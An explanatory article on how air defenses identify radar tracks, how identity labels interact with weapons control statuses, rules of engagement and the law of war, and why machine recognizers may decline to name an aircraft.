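# Unknown Air Tracks and Machine Recognizers That Decline to Answer: Combat Identification, Rules for Firing and Friendly Fire

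## How an aircraft on a radar screen is given an identity

Air defense forces keep a record, called a track, of every aircraft or missile that their sensors detect. A track includes the object's position, motion and identity, such as friend, hostile, neutral or unknown. Determining that identity accurately enough to support a decision on whether to fire is called combat identification. A mistake can lead a crew to shoot down a friendly aircraft or let an attacker through to its target.

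*Who Goes There* (1993), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, attributes 24 percent of American combat deaths in the 1991 Persian Gulf War, across all forces, to friendly fire. From older casualty surveys, the analysts judged that 15 to 20 percent may be normal, far above the 2 percent military writers usually quoted. They did not think friendly fire could be eliminated. Very strict rules on firing could lead to more deaths from enemy fire than they prevented from friendly fire.

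Software now does part of the identifying. A program called a recognizer compares what a sensor picks up from an aircraft with a stock of known aircraft types and returns the name of one of them. Some recognizers can also return no name, and somebody then has to decide how to label the track. "Unknown" may not be the right label, because air defenders already use that word in a precise sense and have similar labels that mean something else.

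Much of what the public can read about American practice comes from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), a manual for all the US services. A new edition replaced it on 6 April 2023. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2023) followed that June, after its editors had compared their text with the new edition. Their *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* lists one change related to identification, which replaces "attaining" with "achieving" in the definition of combat identification. This weakly suggests that the 2017 account of identification still holds in substance.

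### From detection to evidence

Suppose a ship's radar picks up an object ninety miles out, at 20,000 feet, flying toward a defended port at 400 knots. The system opens a track before anyone has asked what the object is.

The Office of Technology Assessment divided what comes next into detection, classification, a decision to attack and the attack itself, a sequence that may take only seconds. Classification is a series of increasingly narrow questions. In the office's example from land warfare, a soldier sees a warm blob through a thermal sight. It may be a rock or a vehicle. A vehicle may have wheels or tracks, and a tracked vehicle may be a tank or a troop carrier. A tank may be American or foreign, and a foreign tank may belong to an ally or to the enemy. An aircraft raises a similar series of questions, beginning with whether the radar has found an aircraft at all and ending with who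 is flying it.

For the object off the port, the quickest evidence is likely to come from IFF, short for identification friend or foe. The ship sends a coded radio query, and a friendly aircraft with a working transponder and the right code answers automatically. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Airspace Control* (2024) treats this kind of electronic interrogation as the primary means of identification. The current military version is Mode 5, which NATO now requires on any platform entering a theater of operations. It replaces Mode 4, whose procedures the US services were still working to strengthen when they wrote ALSA's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002), though Denmark and the Netherlands both attached notes to the 2024 NATO document saying they had not finished fitting Mode 5.

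A valid reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is poor evidence that it is an enemy, because friendly aircraft can also fail to reply. An enemy aircraft lacks the code, but a friendly one may have a broken transponder, an ally's aircraft may lack the right equipment, and many small drones never had a transponder. Friendly fighters are sometimes shot down by mistake, as happened when the cruiser USS Gettysburg hit a US Navy F/A-18 in December 2024. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that IFF can sort aircraft only into friends and unknowns, and that another method is needed to find the enemies among the unknowns. NATO goes further and tells its forces never to rely on the interrogator alone, even when it receives a valid reply, but to check the result against at least one other source. It also restricts "lethal interrogation", a Mode 5 query made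 as part of the firing sequence. Crews may use it only to catch a friend at the last moment, and not to decide an aircraft's identity.

Looking at the aircraft is the oldest alternative. NATO calls visual identification difficult and risky, and notes that crews of visually aimed weapons normally have little time to decide. Guided missiles also reach well beyond the distance at which a person can tell one jet from another. The remaining option is to use sensors that can detect something characteristic of the aircraft without its cooperation, such as its image, its sound or the emissions of its radar. Specialists call this non-cooperative target recognition, and it is the task that recognizers perform.

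### Positive and procedural identification

The Joint Chiefs of Staff group all of these methods under positive identification, meaning identification from physical evidence. Their list includes IFF replies, sight, electronic sensors, non-cooperative recognition, the aircraft's point of origin, and a radar contact that matches an authenticated voice report of position. They distinguish this from procedural identification, which depends on whether the aircraft is following the airspace rules. Planners set routes, heights, headings and times for friendly traffic, and controllers presume that an aircraft following them is friendly. Controllers may presume that an aircraft departing from them is hostile if it has not been positively identified.

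Procedural identification can fail when a lost or damaged friendly aircraft breaks the rules, or when an enemy who has learned the routes keeps to them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that commanders will sometimes have to use it anyway. For example, many enemy aircraft and cruise missiles may attack at once, perhaps with weapons of mass destruction, and waiting for better evidence could let one through. A commander in that position may knowingly take a higher risk of friendly fire.

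Formation assessment is a procedural method in which controllers give the identity of one aircraft to others that appear to be flying with it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the congressional analysts both describe it as guilt by association. It fails when a friendly fighter is chasing an enemy one, because the two appear to be flying together.

NATO divides identification methods into three groups, rather than the Americans' two: cooperative identification, in which the aircraft answers a query or announces itself over a secure data link; non-cooperative identification, in which sensors detect a signature and pattern-recognition software classifies it; and procedural identification. The American division puts a recognizer's result in the same group as an IFF reply, while NATO separates them. NATO's division is more useful here because an IFF reply, unlike a recognizer's result, comes from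 the friendly side's own equipment and is direct evidence of whose aircraft it is.

### The seven identities

The labels come from a standard for map and display symbols. The Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (2014) cites a NATO agreement, STANAG 1241, in its definitions, so the United States and its NATO allies share the basic vocabulary. The meanings below closely follow the 2014 wording, although the department has since issued a later edition, *Joint Military Symbology* (2022).

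| Identity | Meaning | Display color |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | A track that is available for reporting but has not gone through the identification process | Yellow |
| Unknown | An evaluated track that still lacks an identification | Yellow |
| Assumed friend | A track that operators take for a friend because of its characteristics, behavior or origin | Cyan |
| Friend | A track belonging to a declared, presumed or recognized friendly nation, faction or group | Cyan |
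| Neutral | A track whose characteristics, behavior, origin or nationality indicate that it neither supports nor opposes friendly forces | Green |
| Suspect | A track that is potentially hostile because of its characteristics, behavior, origin or nationality | Red |
| Hostile | A track whose characteristics, behavior or origin indicate a threat to friendly forces | Red |

The Department of Defense counts only six of these as standard identities. Pending is a valid track condition, but not an identity. The distinction is easy to miss on a screen because pending and unknown symbols are both yellow and differ only in their frames.

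Pending means that nobody has started checking the track, perhaps because the crew is busy or the track is only a few seconds old, and the right response is to begin. Unknown means that somebody has checked the track and could not identify it. Repeating the same checks will probably not help, so someone must find different evidence or decide without it. If an operator marks an unexamined track as unknown, a commander elsewhere may believe that a proper attempt to identify it has failed.

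However, the definition does not specify how much checking turns a pending track into an evaluated one. A track might be labeled unknown after a single unanswered IFF query, or after ten minutes of work with five sensors and an interceptor alongside, and the label alone does not distinguish the two cases. This matters for a recognizer because its failure to name an aircraft could be the only check anyone has run or the last of many.

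Controllers and pilots have a somewhat richer vocabulary by radio. *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025), a manual that the Air Land Sea Space Application Center (ALSSA) wrote for the US services to share, lists the permitted code words. A pilot says DECLARE to ask what a contact is. The controller may answer FRIENDLY, NEUTRAL, BANDIT (positively identified as an enemy) or HOSTILE. Other possible answers are BOGEY (the contact's identity is unknown), CLEAN (the sensors have no information on the group), FURBALL (friendly and other aircraft are within five nautical miles of each other) and UNABLE. Human controllers can therefore withhold an identity in several ways, some of which give the reason.

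American and NATO usage also differ on some of these words. ALSSA marks DECLARE as having a different meaning in NATO usage and FRIENDLY as absent from the NATO list. It puts neither mark on BOGEY. A mixed force has to settle the differences before it flies, because pilots and controllers will not have time to do so in flight.

The labels "assumed friend" and "suspect" let operators record which way they lean without claiming to know. "Suspect" and "hostile" rest on nearly the same kinds of evidence, but weaker evidence is enough for "suspect", which requires only that the aircraft be "potentially" hostile. An aircraft can remain suspect even while it obeys air traffic control or flies a recognized traffic pattern. The Department of Defense calls such an aircraft a "zombie".

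The display colors make these gradations harder to see. Suspect tracks are red, like hostile ones, and assumed friends are cyan, like friends. An operator glancing at a crowded screen sees the same color for both labels in each pair, with a different border. The same standard lets designers fill the symbols of civilian objects with purple, except for suspect and hostile tracks, which stay red. A civilian airliner marked as suspect therefore loses the color that would have shown it to be civilian.

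Doctrine tends to omit the gradations. NATO describes the outcome of identification as friendly, neutral, hostile or unknown, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the same four as examples. Under that shorter list, a doubtful aircraft can only be classed as unknown.

### Authority and the identification matrix

An operator may assign a label only under identification authority. In American practice, the joint force commander, who leads all the services in an operation, normally delegates this authority to the air component commander or the area air defense commander, who may pass it on to regional and sector commanders. NATO uses the same chain with different titles, and the 2024 edition of its guidance added AWACS radar aircraft as holders of the authority. Commanders are always under pressure to delegate it further down because those at the top cannot label tracks in real time. The Joint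 Chiefs of Staff require that any officer who receives the authority be able to do so.

The commander also approves the criteria for each label and what each label means in that operation, so "hostile" can mean different things in practice in two operations, or in two phases of one. A hostile label does not by itself clear anyone to fire. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish identification authority from commit authority, which permits a unit to prepare an engagement (for example, by sending up a fighter), and from engagement authority, which permits the engagement itself.

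Some weapon systems, including the Patriot missile system and ships with the Aegis combat system, can assign identities automatically. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that this can reduce the crew's workload and speed up identification when the sky is crowded, but warn that it can also lead to mistaken identification, friendly fire, attacks on civilians and accidental protection for the enemy. A more recent handbook from JIATF 401, a US counter-drone task force, gives AI a narrower role. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New JIATF 401 Handbook Reframes Counter-Drone Defense Around Five First Principles*, the handbook describes AI as a tool for sorting sensor data and flagging anomalies, and leaves the choice of what to engage to others.

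To keep labels consistent among many operators, staffs write the criteria into an identification matrix. The name suggests a grid, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe it as a logic tree for categorizing a track and following it for as long as it remains in the area. Operators work through questions in a fixed order until one of them yields a label, and they can go through them again when the evidence changes. Each operation has its own criteria, and the services' shared manual on the subject, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air and Missile Defense* (2023), is open only to people with a government login. A much simplified invention shows the principle:

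| Step | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the aircraft give a valid Mode 5 reply, and does another source agree? | Friend | Step 2 |
| 2 | Is it keeping to a safe-passage route at the set height and speed? | Assumed friend | Step 3 |
| 3 | Does it match a civilian flight plan? | Neutral | Step 4 |
| 4 | Has a pilot or a sensor identified it as a type that only the enemy flies? | Hostile | Step 5 |
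| 5 | Is it coming from enemy-held territory? | Suspect | Unknown |

The aircraft approaching the port gives no reply and is not on a safe-passage route. The code word for failing the safe-passage test is GOPHER, which ALSSA reserves for operations whose matrix includes that test. The aircraft also matches no flight plan. At step 4, the ship's recognizer examines its radar signature and returns no name.

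The tree has no branch for a recognizer that gives no name. The answer to step 4 is no, just as it would be if the recognizer had named a type that both sides fly, or if the ship had carried no recognizer. Step 5 then labels the aircraft suspect if it comes from enemy territory and unknown if it does not. Someone writing a real matrix could add a branch, but would first have to decide what the absence of a name is evidence of.

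Correctly labeling an aircraft unknown does not settle how to treat it. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, crews of Navy fighters defending an aircraft carrier in wartime presume that an approaching aircraft is hostile unless it can show otherwise. The office also said that crews of fighters covering a wide area presume it might be friendly, because later layers of the defense will get another chance at it. Standing orders on when units may fire, known as weapons control status, determine much of this in advance.

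### Type, allegiance and intent

People who say they have "identified" an aircraft may mean that they know its type, such as a particular model of fighter, or its allegiance, or that they have worked out its intent, especially whether it is about to attack. They often treat evidence of one as evidence of another.

An aircraft's type used to be a fair guide to its allegiance. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that when NATO faced the Warsaw Pact, everybody knew which weapons belonged to which side. By 1993 its analysts expected identification by type to grow harder, because enemies and allies might own the same hardware. In the Gulf War, both France and Iraq had already flown the same French fighter, the Mirage F1. Small drones have made the problem much worse. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that many drones in American and allied service carry no IFF and are similar or identical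 to the ones that threaten them. Even when a recognizer names such a drone correctly, its operator learns almost nothing about who launched it. ALSSA's radio vocabulary has a word separate from type, FLAVOR, for a nationality that someone has established by sight.

Allegiance doesn't reliably show intent either. International air corridors stay open to civilian aircraft, including those an adversary operates, until the responsible authority closes the route, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff instruct planners to write their rules accordingly. An airliner in such a corridor can be known to belong to an enemy country and still have no hostile intent. US forces may also use force in self-defense against an aircraft that commits a hostile act or demonstrates hostile intent. That judgment depends on what the aircraft does, and the need for it can arise before anyone knows the aircraft's type.

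The seven labels mix these questions. A friend is a track that belongs to a friendly nation or group, while the definition of hostile is based on threat and doesn't mention nationality. Since 2008 the Department of Defense has called the scale "standard identity" instead of "affiliation". The broader name fits better because a label combines judgments about allegiance and danger, and the aircraft's type is only one input to it.

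### Recognizers and their libraries

A recognizer usually identifies only an aircraft's type. Its designers fix the set of types it can name, called its library, when they program it or train it on recorded examples. To classify a new aircraft, it measures features of the sensor signal, such as the pattern of a radar echo, and scores how well they fit each type in the library. It then returns the name of the type with the best score. A reject output is any result in which it returns no name. Designers may want one when two types fit about equally well or when none fits.

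Without that option, a recognizer has to give every object a name from its library, because it always picks the type with the highest score. The percentages that many recognizers attach to their answers do not solve this problem. Suppose an aircraft scores 12, 11 and 8 against a library of three types, where a higher score means a better fit. A common formula, the softmax, raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all three, which gives 72, 27 and 1 percent. An aircraft that fits all three types much worse, with scores of 2, 1 and −2, gets the same percentages, because the formula depends only on the differences between the scores, not on how well any of the types fits. If the aircraft off the port is a new kind of drone and the library contains only a fighter, an airliner and a cruise missile, the operator will see one of those three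 names on the screen, possibly with a high percentage beside it.

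## When doctrine and law permit fire at an unknown aircraft

Suppose the ship's recognizer declines to identify an aircraft that is not coming from enemy territory, and the operator labels it unknown. At 400 knots, the aircraft will cover ninety miles in under fifteen minutes. The crew cannot tell from the label alone whether they may shoot, because that depends on their standing orders, who holds the authority to fire, what the aircraft does next and the law of war. A commander can change some of these while the aircraft is approaching.

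### Weapons control status and the seven labels

The weapons control status is the most important standing order. The area air defense commander sets it and may delegate that authority. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define three statuses. Under weapons free, the least restrictive, units may fire on any target not positively identified as friendly. Under weapons tight, the normal status, they may fire only on targets identified as hostile. Under weapons hold, they may fire only in self-defense or when proper higher authority orders it. The definitions of "free" and "tight" both refer to the current rules of engagement, the orders on when and against whom a force may fire.

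Applying these definitions to the seven labels gives the following table, which leaves self-defense aside.

| Track identity | Weapons free | Weapons tight | Weapons hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pending | May fire | May not fire | Only on order |
| Unknown | May fire | May not fire | Only on order |
| Assumed friend | Depends on whether the rules of engagement accept the evidence as positive | May not fire | Only on order |
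| Friend | May not fire | May not fire | Only on order |
| Neutral | May fire on the bare wording, but the law of war normally forbids it | May not fire | Only on order |
| Suspect | May fire | May not fire, unless the rules of engagement count suspects as hostile | Only on order |
| Hostile | May fire | May fire | Only on order |

Under weapons tight, a crew may fire on an aircraft only if they have evidence that it is hostile. Under weapons free, they may fire unless they have positive evidence that it is friendly. A recognizer that returns no name provides neither kind of evidence, so the crew may fire on the same unknown track under weapons free but not under weapons tight.

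The change can also happen without a new order. A status applies to a set area and time, and commanders can set different ones for different weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff mention weapons free zones around key government infrastructure while the surrounding area remains tight or on hold. If the port has such a zone, the aircraft loses its protection when it enters. American forces generally pass the status by voice and text chat, not over the data links that carry the tracks, so crews have to combine the status and the tracks themselves.

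The definitions also set unequal standards of proof. Under weapons free, an aircraft is protected from fire only if someone has "positively" identified it as friendly, which takes physical evidence. Under weapons tight, the test for identifying an aircraft as hostile omits the word "positively". Read literally, the weapons free definition would permit fire at a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder even if it followed its safe-passage route exactly, because keeping to a route is only procedural evidence. Under weapons tight, an aircraft that strays from the route could be classed as hostile on procedural evidence alone. The staff who write the rules of engagement can close both gaps and would be wise to do so.

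Taken alone, the wording of weapons free allows a crew to fire on a pending track, an aircraft that nobody has tried to identify. That is harder to justify under a separate instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which tells units to take every opportunity "within tactical timelines" to resolve doubts about a track and its identity before firing. A crew that fires on an unexamined track with ten minutes to spare has not done that, though a crew with only fifteen seconds may have.

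Commanders announce the likelihood of an air attack by color: white for improbable, yellow for probable, and red for imminent or in progress. When the color changes, they should reconsider the weapons control status, among other things, but the color does not determine the status.

### Permission to prepare and permission to fire

A unit can fire only if the cell reads "may fire", and often that is not enough. The unit also needs engagement authority, the permission to fire at a particular track. This authority passes down the same chain of command as identification authority and can go as far as a single battery.

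Commit authority covers only preparation, such as telling a missile battery to track and target the aircraft. Even when one unit holds both commit and engagement authority, the Joint Chiefs of Staff treat the decision to engage as separate. As a conflict develops, a commander may delegate commit authority to the tactical level and keep engagement authority at a higher level, so that a junior officer does not widen the war by accident.

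The most useful response to an unknown aircraft is often to commit a fighter to intercept it. This doesn't require a hostile label, and the pilot may be able to identify an aircraft that the sensors could not. However, a fighter must be within reach and have enough time to intercept, and neither may be the case with a cruise missile.

How much a unit can decide alone also depends on the mode of control. Under centralized control, the usual mode for engaging aircraft, the unit must ask a higher headquarters for permission to engage each track. Under decentralized control, the headquarters monitors the unit and steps in only when necessary, for instance to stop an attack on a friendly aircraft. A unit that has lost all communications operates autonomously, following the last status and rules it received. A unit under weapons free may therefore fire on an unknown track without a headquarters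 reviewing the decision.

The authority to order fire can depend on the type of target. In an example given by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the smallest short-range air defense units hold engagement authority for cruise missiles and drones, missile batteries hold it for ballistic missiles, and a sector commander or someone more senior keeps it for enemy airplanes. The weapons control status may also differ between ballistic missiles and other threats. If the recognizer cannot distinguish an airplane from a cruise missile, the crew may be unsure who has the authority to decide whether to fire. Speed and altitude will often distinguish the two, but a slow cruise missile and a light airplane can look alike on radar.

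The Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), which advises commanders but does not bind them, describes a further layer of delegation, in which a base commander receives authority to use the base's own weapons inside a defined zone around it. The paper recommends delegating air defense authorities to the lowest practical level consistent with the rules of engagement and the wider defense plan. Such delegation saves time but moves the decision to people who may see less of the overall air picture.

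Once a crew has begun an engagement, a late identification can still stop it. "Cease engagement" halts the firing sequence but lets missiles already in flight continue to the target. "Hold fire" is an emergency order that also requires the crew to prevent missiles in flight from hitting, if technically possible. Of the two orders, only "hold fire" can therefore protect a friendly aircraft whose transponder answers after launch. "Hold fire" is easy to confuse with "weapons hold", which is a status and not an order about one target.

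### Self-defense against an unidentified aircraft

A unit under attack has the right to defend itself under every weapons control status, and American unit commanders have an obligation as well as a right to do so. The standing rules of engagement, dated June 2005, set out the terms. The Department of Defense (2023) released them, with deletions, after a Freedom of Information Act request, and the Air Force still cited them in 2025.

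The two grounds for self-defense are a hostile act and hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other persons or property that the rules designate. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent use of force against any of these. Both terms also cover force, used or threatened, that would impede American forces in their mission. Officers at any level may judge whether an attack is imminent, using all the facts known to them at the time. The Department of Defense notes that imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous."

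Neither definition mentions the aircraft's identity. If the unknown aircraft off the port launches a missile at the ship, the crew may shoot back under weapons hold without knowing what the aircraft is or who sent it. Under weapons free and weapons tight, a unit directly threatened by a missile may normally engage it whether a friend or foe fired it.

Hostile intent is much harder to judge than a hostile act. Before an aircraft launches anything, the evidence of intent is likely to be its course, speed, altitude and radio silence, which an operator may already have used in trying to label it. A crew that could not call the aircraft hostile on this evidence may then conclude from it that the aircraft is about to attack. In the section of the rules on operations at sea, the Department of Defense warns that no list of actions will define hostile intent in every case. It begins to say when missile-capable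 aircraft may display such intent, but censors removed the rest of that sentence before release. Applying even the surviving words requires knowing that the aircraft can carry missiles, which an unrecognized radar signature does not establish.

When time and circumstances permit, forces acting in self-defense should warn the other side and give it a chance to withdraw. They may use force only while the hostile act or intent continues, and no more than a decisive response requires. Self-defense extends to other American forces nearby, but only the President or the Secretary of Defense can authorize the defense of foreign forces or foreign nationals. If the port belongs to an ally and the aircraft threatens only people in the port, the ship's captain may need that authorization before firing.

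Under wartime rules, once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, American units may attack it on sight, even if it has committed no hostile act. Identity then becomes decisive again, because the crew must know that the aircraft belongs to the declared force. A declaration against an enemy's air force is little help in deciding whether to fire at a track that might be an airliner.

Ships from different countries can reach different answers on whether they may fire at the same aircraft, because some governments attach conditions to their participation in a joint operation. American forces under multinational command follow the multinational rules if the Secretary of Defense has authorized it, but keep their own right of self-defense. Rules of engagement may also forbid air-to-air shots beyond visual range or across a border, and a pilot under such a rule cannot take those shots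 even where the table lists "may fire."

### When a commander accepts a weaker identification

The Joint Chiefs of Staff call for combat identification with the highest confidence possible, using every available method of positive identification, because the decision to fire is normally among the most critical a commander makes. If no positive identification is available, the aim is to reach whatever level of confidence the rules of engagement will support.

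In the kind of mass raid already mentioned, a commander may accept weaker methods of identifying hostile aircraft in order to stop leakers, the attackers that get through a defense. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this position "low confidence-high risk". The commander makes this choice, not the operator at the screen.

The two instructions are compatible if "highest possible" means the highest possible in the time available, which may be only ten seconds. But the permission goes further and lets a commander choose in advance a faster, less reliable method for a whole class of tracks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff attach no probability to either instruction, so two commanders facing the same raid could set quite different standards and both be following doctrine.

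The passage on leakers concerns the evidence needed to call a track hostile, not general permission to fire on unknown tracks. A commander who wants to stop more leakers can keep weapons tight and lower the standard for "hostile", or leave the standard alone and declare weapons free. The same aircraft might be shot down either way, but it will be logged as hostile in the first case and unknown in the second. Lowering the standard hides the uncertainty, because everyone who receives the track sees a hostile symbol and may not know how little evidence supports it. Declaring weapons free keeps the label accurate but exposes every other unidentified aircraft in the area to fire. A recognizer's failure to name an aircraft therefore probably should not be recorded as "hostile", even during a raid in which the commander has decided to fire on such aircraft.

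In 2002 the services considered the related problem of what to do if Mode 4 became unreliable. ALSA listed changes to the identification matrix and the rules of engagement as separate options. It also suggested redrawing the zones where each weapon may engage, relying more on data links, and paying closer attention to the procedures friendly aircraft follow when returning to their own side. Those last measures are attractive because they reduce the number of unidentified friendly aircraft instead of making it easier to shoot at them.

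There is a similar tension in the guidance on joint engagement zones, where fighters and surface-to-air missiles operate together in the same airspace. The Joint Chiefs of Staff consider such a zone appropriate only when commanders have high confidence in the shared air picture and enough control to keep missiles from targeting friendly fighters. But they also give low-flying cruise missiles as a reason to use one, because stopping them may require every available weapon, at some accepted risk to friendly aircraft. The air picture is likely to be at its worst during a mass raid, so commanders will sometimes have this reason to use a zone when its conditions are hard to meet.

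### What the law requires when there is doubt

Rules of engagement must comply with the law of war, so a weapons control status cannot make an unlawful attack lawful. The most detailed treaty rules on doubtful targets are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Under Article 52, an attacker who is in doubt must presume that objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses and schools, are not in military use. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, and requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian.

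The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts parts of it as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. In 2015 the Defense Department's Law of War Manual said that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. The July 2023 revision instead requires commanders and other decision-makers to presume that a person or object is protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates a military objective.

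Under this test the label "unknown" is a poor basis for an attack, because failing to identify an aircraft does not show that it is military. The circumstances may provide the missing information. If an object is flying at wave height toward a warship, during a missile raid and far from any air route, the crew knows a good deal about it even if no recognizer can identify it. By the same reasoning, weapons free may be lawful when a commander has closed an area to civil traffic, confirmed that the closure is working and routed friendly aircraft elsewhere, since there is then some reason to believe that any remaining aircraft is hostile. The same order would be very hard to defend if airliners still crossed the area. Firing on a track labeled neutral, which the bare definition of weapons free also permits, would be even harder to defend.

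Civil aircraft have further protection in peacetime. After a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983, states agreed on Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. It bars governments from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight and from endangering the people on board when they intercept one. The article preserves states' rights under the United Nations Charter, including self-defense. In wartime the convention does not limit the warring states' freedom of action, and the law of war governs instead. Under that law an airliner is still a civilian object, and an attacker may not target it unless its use makes it a military objective.

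Lawyers disagree about how far the protocol's rules apply to a fast-moving track. Article 49 applies the protocol's rules on protecting civilians to warfare that may affect civilians or civilian objects on land, and otherwise leaves the law of sea and air combat unchanged. On a strict reading, most of these rules do not cover a ship that fires at an aircraft over open water. Article 57 still requires "all reasonable precautions" at sea and in the air, which the International Committee of the Red Cross, in its 1987 commentary, interpreted as slightly less demanding than "all feasible precautions". Other lawyers argue that customary law requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from military targets everywhere, so the treaty's geographic limits make little practical difference.

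Lawyers also disagree about what the presumption of civilian status applies to. Article 52 protects objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, which seems to assume that the attacker can already tell a school from a barracks. An unknown radar track may be an airliner or a bomber, so the attacker can't tell whether it is that kind of object. Lawyers who find Article 52 unhelpful here can still turn to Article 50, which covers people, because there may be civilians aboard, but that argument doesn't work for a drone because it has no one aboard.

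The United Kingdom and the Red Cross also differ on how much doubt counts. When it ratified the protocol in 1998, the United Kingdom declared that the presumption about persons applies only where substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. The Red Cross took a stricter position in its 2005 study of customary law, rejecting any automatic assumption that a doubtful object may be attacked and calling for a careful assessment of whether the evidence is sufficient. The two positions may well lead to the same decision about an aircraft two minutes away. They are more likely to lead to different decisions when the crew has time for another check and chooses not to make it.

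The most practical guidance comes from a non-binding 2009 manual on air and missile warfare, written by a group of experts convened at Harvard. Under the manual, an attacker should verify that an aircraft is a military objective by the best means available, given how immediate the threat is. Relevant evidence includes sight, replies to radio warnings, infrared, radar and electronic signatures, identification codes, flight behavior and information from air traffic control. A recognizer uses only one or two of these. If it returns no name and there is time to radio the aircraft or ask air traffic control, the attacker has presumably not yet met the duty to verify.

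### Small drones that carry no transponder

Small drones are hard to fit into these rules because many, including friendly ones, cannot answer an IFF query. The Department of the Army's *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS)* (2023), a manual for brigades and smaller units, applies the same three weapons control statuses to them. Under free, soldiers engage any drone not positively identified as friendly. Under tight, they engage only drones identified as hostile. A brigade may set one status for drones and another for airplanes or helicopters, so that soldiers can fire freely at small drones without endangering aircraft with people aboard. How safe this is depends on how well the firing crew can tell drones from other aircraft.

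The Department of the Army asks observers to identify a drone's category or exact make and model by noting its number of rotors, wingspan, tail shape and anything it is carrying. Since both sides may fly the same model, observers have to judge allegiance mainly by knowing where friendly drones are supposed to be. Battalions get this information from an airspace plan and a shared picture of friendly flights, while smaller units without their own air defense staff depend on others to send it. A platoon under weapons free with an out-of-date plan may well shoot down its own brigade's drone.

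In its manual, the Department of the Army accepts that units will sometimes shoot down friendly drones. A commander can pass authority to engage drones down to lower units, but has to balance a quicker response against the loss of friendly ones. Losing a small drone is easier to accept than losing a fighter because nobody is aboard, although the unit it was watching over may suffer. The Army also tells soldiers how to respond to an unidentified drone without deciding whether to fire. They should treat it as a possible sign of an imminent attack, freeze so that it does not detect movement, and take cover once they judge that it is not watching them.

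According to the Air Force, base commanders inside the United States normally defend their installations under the standing rules for the use of force or under federal law, unless a war plan or national order is in effect. Under the rules of engagement, commanders may use any lawful weapon that isn't restricted, but under the rules for the use of force, they need the Secretary of Defense's approval for weapons and tactics not already on the list. Air defense missions over the homeland still come under the rules of engagement, so an unknown airplane approaching Washington and an unknown quadcopter above an army depot can fall under different rules.

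Until a policy memorandum of 8 December 2025, base commanders could engage a drone only within the installation's fence line (Breaking Defense, 2026). The memorandum replaces about ten older ones and lets commanders act beyond the fence, according to *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, a fact sheet from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense). Unauthorized surveillance of a protected facility now counts as a threat. Commanders judge threats on the "totality of circumstances", and the department deliberately left out what it calls overly prescriptive engagement criteria.

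Hostile intent under the standing rules of engagement involves a threat of force, and a drone with a camera may threaten none. The new policy lets a commander act against an unidentified drone without establishing who is flying it or whether it is armed, provided the circumstances indicate unauthorized surveillance. In the Department of War's *JIATF-401 Announces Updated Guidance to Counter Drone Threats in the Homeland*, Brigadier General Matt Ross, who directs the department's counter-drone task force, called unauthorized flights a surveillance threat even before they cross the perimeter. The policy is workable where the base knows which flights it has authorized. It is riskier beyond the fence, where a hobbyist or surveyor may be hard to tell from a spy. The public summaries of the memorandum do not explain how a commander should tell them apart.

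However, forces can act against a drone without shooting at it. The task force's June 2026 handbook lists the options in order: detect, deny, disrupt and defeat, with discipline as the habit that links them. *Inside Unmanned Systems' Small Drones, Big Problems* reports that the handbook treats physical destruction as a last resort, partly because falling debris and stray rounds can hurt bystanders. Denial means hiding or moving whatever the drone was sent to observe, and disruption means degrading its control link or navigation. A base can hide its aircraft without knowing whose drone is overhead. Jamming needs more care, since a friendly drone may be using the same frequency.

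The handbook's example of a failure to identify is Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, where unidentified drones appeared on and off for 17 days in December 2023. No one fired a shot, but the drones disrupted the base, and the Air Force moved F-22 fighters elsewhere before officials could establish what was flying, who was flying it or why. The doctrine about raids and leakers hardly applies to this case, because 17 days is ample time to look for more evidence.

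In the handbook, "discipline" means clear rules of engagement, clear authority to act, and rehearsed procedures for cases in which identification is incomplete. Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (2026) presented the handbook as a practical aid to shared understanding for government, industry and universities, so it is not binding. Installation commanders set the binding details for their own sites. The December 2025 memorandum gave each of them 60 days to issue procedures, and neighboring bases may respond differently to the same unidentified drone.

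## Why a recognizer declines to answer, and how each kind of reject is computed

The ship's recognizer returned no name for the aircraft off the port, and any of four things could explain why. The aircraft may fit two library types about equally well. It may be a type the library lacks. The radar may have had a poor view of it because of long range, an awkward viewing angle, jamming or too little time. Or some equipment may have failed and sent the recognizer bad data, or none. A crew that sees only "don't know" cannot tell which of these happened, although each calls for a different response.

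| Cause | What an operator could do |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity between known types | Ask for the shortlist, then look for evidence that separates the types on it, such as a radar signal that only one of them emits |
| Novelty | Stop relying on the recognizer for this track, use other means such as radio or an interceptor, and save the recording for the people who maintain the library |
| Poor data | Look again for longer, from another angle, on another frequency or with another sensor |
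| Technical fault or missing input | Run the equipment's self-test, switch to a backup and disregard the result, which carries no information about the aircraft |

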